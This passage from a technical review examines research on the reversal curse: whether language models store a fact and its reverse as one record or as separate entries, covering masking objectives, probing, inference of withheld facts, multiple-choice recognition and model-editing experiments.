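Coda-Forno and colleagues tested which of the two explanations is right, but for masking objectives, not reversed text. They compared ordinary next-token prediction with two kinds of masking. The first was masked language modelling in BERT-Large, a 340-million-parameter model that reads the text on both sides of each hidden token. For the second, they used Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, with the left-to-right version described earlier, in which a sentence with hidden parts comes before the complete sentence.

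Three of their four datasets were the fictitious celebrities, the comparisons between nonsense words and the hierarchy of animals and objects. They trained small models from scratch on the fourth, Simple Reversal, which has 1,000 entities and 20 relations. Its sentences each have three tokens, such as "A > B" or its reverse, "B < A". Of the 40,000 possible sentences, the researchers held out the reverse versions of 200 facts as the test. The other datasets also included some facts in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations are reversible. Ordinary next-token prediction still scored near zero on the held-out facts.

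Both kinds of masking did better. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers hid other parts of the sentence but never the source. All figures are reverse recall in per cent.

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right masking | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |

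The models in the last column saw the source and the target together in every example, and the masked language models could use context from both sides, but that was not enough. The left-to-right version had to write the source at the start of the complete sentence, but it could copy the source from the visible part just before. This is probably the same shortcut that made repeated names useless in the biographies.

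The forward direction follows the same rule. When the researchers hid the source (A) and the relation during training but always left the target (B) visible, the model scored 0% on the forward question "A > ?". If the model built one record from each sentence, learning to recover A from B should have helped it recover B from A.

Predicting the source is not always enough. On Simple Reversal, left-to-right masking worked to some degree whenever it hid the source in some examples, but masked language modelling worked reliably only when it hid the source in some examples and the target in others. Coda-Forno and colleagues do not explain this difference.

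They also checked whether the models had learned only that A and B go together. If so, B should bring up A even where A would be wrong. They gave the successful models the prompt "B > ?". In the nonsense dataset, for example, models trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon" were given "glon are more dangerous than". The models never answered with A. The reverse record therefore depends on the relation as well as the entity. Models trained on reversed text do not always pass this kind of check, as the three-entity chains showed when the copies had no delimiters.

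### Distances between a fact and its reverse

To look for a shared representation, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the activity inside the feed-forward layers at the point where the model fills in the missing entity. For a forward fact, this is where it predicts B after "A >". For the reverse fact, it is where it predicts A after "B <". They compared pairs of these activity vectors, u and v, by cosine distance:

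d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers averaged it over 20 facts at each layer. They compared a fact's distance from its reverse with its distance from other facts, including some with the same source or relation. In the masked language model, they could also compare a fact with its answer hidden to the same fact with its answer visible, to see how close two versions of the same fact can be.

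The reverse fact was far from the forward fact in both kinds of model, and in the masked language model it was about as far away as an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model stores the two directions as distinct entries.

However, the measurement is biased towards finding separate copies. When the activity is measured, the model is preparing to write B in one case and A in the other, so the activity would differ even if both answers came from a single record. Comparing a fact with itself does not correct for this, because the answer is the same word both times. The researchers reply in part that they expect the two directions only to be closer to each other than to unrelated facts, not identical. That is reasonable, but 20 facts is a small sample, and measuring earlier in the sentence would be a better test.

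### A search for a common reversing step

A model's representations of a fact and its reverse could be far apart and still be related in a regular way. In word vectors, for example, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If a model had learned reversal as a general operation, the step from a fact to its reverse might likewise be similar for every fact.

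Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this by subtracting one activity vector from another:

Δ(reverse) = fact − its own reverse
Δ(other) = fact − some other fact

They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that separates vectors with one flat boundary, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. Guessing would score 50%. With left-to-right masking, the probe could not tell the difference vector between a fact and its reverse from the one between a fact and either an unrelated fact or one with the same relation. With masked language modelling, it had trouble mainly when the other fact had the same source.

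The researchers conclude that neither model uses a common reversing step, but they add that this applies only to linear structure and that a systematic nonlinear mapping could still exist. However, the probe could miss even a fixed linear mapping. Suppose that multiplying any forward fact x by the same matrix R gives its reverse. The difference between the two is then (I − R)x, where I is the identity matrix, and it changes with every fact. The probe tests for something that all the differences have in common, which may not exist.

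The two measurements also give conflicting results on how strongly the models group facts by source. The grouping is stronger with left-to-right masking when measured by distance, but stronger with masked language modelling when measured by the probe. The paper bases its conclusion on the probe. These geometric details are therefore much less certain than the 0% scores, which do not depend on how the activity vectors are interpreted.

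### From masking to reversed text

No published study appears to have made such measurements on models trained with reversed, reordered or rewritten text. Any claim that those models also store separate copies is therefore inferred from the work on masking and the transfer and birth-date results.

The model plausibly stores the reverse fact as a second copy, because a reversed copy of the text supplies the signal that Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. Reversed text also looks quite different from normal text, and delimiters separate it further, so little in training pushes the model to connect the two. However, reversing a whole pre-training corpus gives the model far more varied practice than a few thousand short sentences do, and that might lead to a more regular structure.

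Masked models do share something between the two word orders, as Jeon and colleagues show in a one-layer model. When the model sees B at position j and has to fill in position i, B contributes this amount to the score for A:

α(i, j) × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of their positions, although the attention weight α(i, j) does depend on position. Training a model to fill in a hidden A in "A is B" therefore raises the same Y(A, B) that it later needs to complete "B is ?", even if it has never seen B written before A. Jeon and colleagues trained models this way only on sequences with the source first. Reverse accuracy was between 34% and 56%, depending on sequence length, while a comparable next-token model scored 0%.

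How a model represents position affects this transfer. With ALiBi, which only adds a distance-based term to the attention scores, reverse accuracy rose above 99% in sequences of 10 and 20 tokens. With a learned vector for each absolute position, which changes what each word contributes, it was 12% and 28%.

But the model predicts B from A using Y(B, A), a different entry in the table, which it learns from different examples where B is hidden. So the model uses the same entry for both word orders, but a separate entry for each direction. The result is compatible with the two directions being stored separately, and it shows that a masked model can learn the reverse entry without any reversed text.

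### Models that infer withheld facts

The best evidence for a single record comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained left-to-right models with 206 million parameters from scratch on bare statements such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall". The statements described 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half the families, the data included all 36 facts about who is whose husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother or sister. For the other half, it left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, which the models had to infer from the rest.

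All 27 models learned the training sentences perfectly, but their accuracy on the withheld facts depended on weight decay. With weight decay below 1.0, every model did badly. At higher values, some models reached nearly perfect accuracy and others still failed, and runs with the same setting could succeed or fail depending on the random starting point.

Kim and colleagues then examined one model that had succeeded and one that had not. For each relation, they tried to fit a matrix M that made sᵀMo close to 1 for true pairs and 0 for false ones. In the successful model's middle layers, matrices fitted on 125 families picked out the right relative in 125 other families more than 95% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The matrices also passed an inversion test, in which the transpose of the "husband" matrix had to identify wives. The other model did not show this structure, which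 lets one record serve both directions.

Next-token prediction can therefore produce a shared representation, so the architecture does not force a model to store separate records. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The facts formed a dense network, hundreds of families had every relation stated, and the weight decay was at least ten times the common value of 0.1. Everyone in a family also had the same middle and last name, so the model only had to choose the right first name from ten. The choice was easier still because only three people in a family fit any one relation.

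The withheld facts also follow from combinations of other facts. For example, if A's husband is B and B's son is C, then C's father is B. The successful model may have combined facts instead of reversing a single one, although that would still be inference, not recall of a second copy.

Kitouni and colleagues also found signs of more regular structure under their masking objective. They projected the entity representations from the three-entity task onto the two directions of greatest variation. After next-token training, the entities formed disconnected groups, with no apparent symmetry for those the model had never seen backwards. After masked training, held-out and training entities formed similar patterns, shifted relative to each other. This is weaker evidence than the matrices because it rests on how a two-dimensional plot looks. This finding and that of Coda-Forno and colleagues could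 both be right, since this one concerns how the model arranges entities, while theirs concerns its activity for whole facts.

### Answers a model can pick but not produce

Models can often recognise a reverse answer that they can't produce. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* takes this as a sign that they understand A and B are equivalent and only lack the ability to recall the fact backwards. The study finetuned six chat models on the fictitious celebrities and tested them with open and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores across the models. Open-question scores are the percentage of words in the correct answer that appeared in the response.

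| Training order | Name asked, open | Name asked, four options | Description asked, open | Description asked, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |

After name-first training, the models almost never produced the name but chose it from four options about 65% to 78% of the time. Either a single record that works both ways or a forward record alone would explain the multiple-choice result, because a forward record lets a model check each name among the options.

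The description-first results support the forward record. A two-way record should work equally well whichever order the training text used, but the models trained on description-first text scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions. They failed to choose names that they could produce when given no options. This fits the models' tendency to look up biographical facts by name, because the training text never put a name before its description.

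According to the study, the description-first results make a simpler explanation unlikely to be complete, namely that the models choose whichever option appeared most often alongside the words in the question. This is a good argument, since names and descriptions appeared together just as often in both training orders. The study also measured how much each part of the prompt influenced the chosen option. In the middle and later layers, names had more influence than descriptions, whether they were in the question or among the options.

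A multiple-choice score doesn't reliably show what a model has stored, because a model can score high without a stored copy of the reverse fact and can score at chance on a fact it produces correctly in another format.

Calderon and colleagues argue that newer models store both directions and fail only at retrieval, but their argument has the same problem. Besides multiple-choice scores, they cite the gains from reasoning before answering. In models built for reasoning, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. But they counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage, or answer a direct question after it. Both tasks test recall of the entity that comes second in the text, so they show only that the model stored the fact in the forward direction, which may be enough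 for reasoning to recover it.

### Editing one direction and testing the other

A more decisive test is to change the forward fact in a model that can already recall it both ways, and then ask the reverse question. Model editing methods make such changes by altering a few of the model's weights. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced a benchmark called BAKE that tests edited models in both directions. Most methods had serious deficiencies in the reverse direction. That is unsurprising in models that suffer from the reversal curse, and we can conclude little from it about models whose training has restored reverse recall.

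Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two models that can predict hidden words from the text on either side. They first traced how LLaDA looks up a fact. In the first layer, attention carries the wording of the relation to the position of the visible entity, and the next few feed-forward layers use the combination as a key. Forward and reverse questions about the same fact therefore use different keys.

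Existing editing methods changed the forward answer in diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream but did not change reverse recall. Guo, Mao and Guo then wrote two values into the weights for each new fact, one for the forward key and one for the reverse key. Accuracy on BAKE's reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. The need for a separate reverse value is consistent with the model storing each direction separately, but it is not conclusive evidence, because such an edit may override the forward answer without changing the record the model originally used to produce it.

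The editing experiment by Kim and colleagues had a different outcome. In models with the matrix structure, changing one fact also changed its reverse and other facts that depend on it. In models without that structure, the direct edit succeeded but the related facts did not change. Because the result can differ between models, an editing test is useful for comparing the two explanations.

Nobody seems to have tested a model trained with reversed text by changing a fact in one direction and then asking about it in the other. The test would need a relation that allows only one partner, such as marriage. A researcher could train a model on "Alice's husband is Bob", together with reversed copies, until it answers correctly in both directions, and then train it further on forward sentences alone until it names Carl as Alice's husband. The researcher would then ask for Bob's wife and Carl's wife.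 If the model stores a single record of the marriage, it should name Alice as Carl's wife and no longer as Bob's. If it stores a separate record for each direction, it should still name Alice as Bob's wife, because the further training did not change the reverse record.

The question about Bob is more informative, because the question about Carl largely repeats the transfer experiment, which reverse-trained models have already failed. But extra training can also make a model forget old answers, so a second group of models should receive the same amount of training on unrelated couples. If Alice becomes less likely as Bob's wife only in the models that learned about Carl, the two directions are stored at least partly together. Comparing the probabilities of the names would show a partial effect that the final answers might not.
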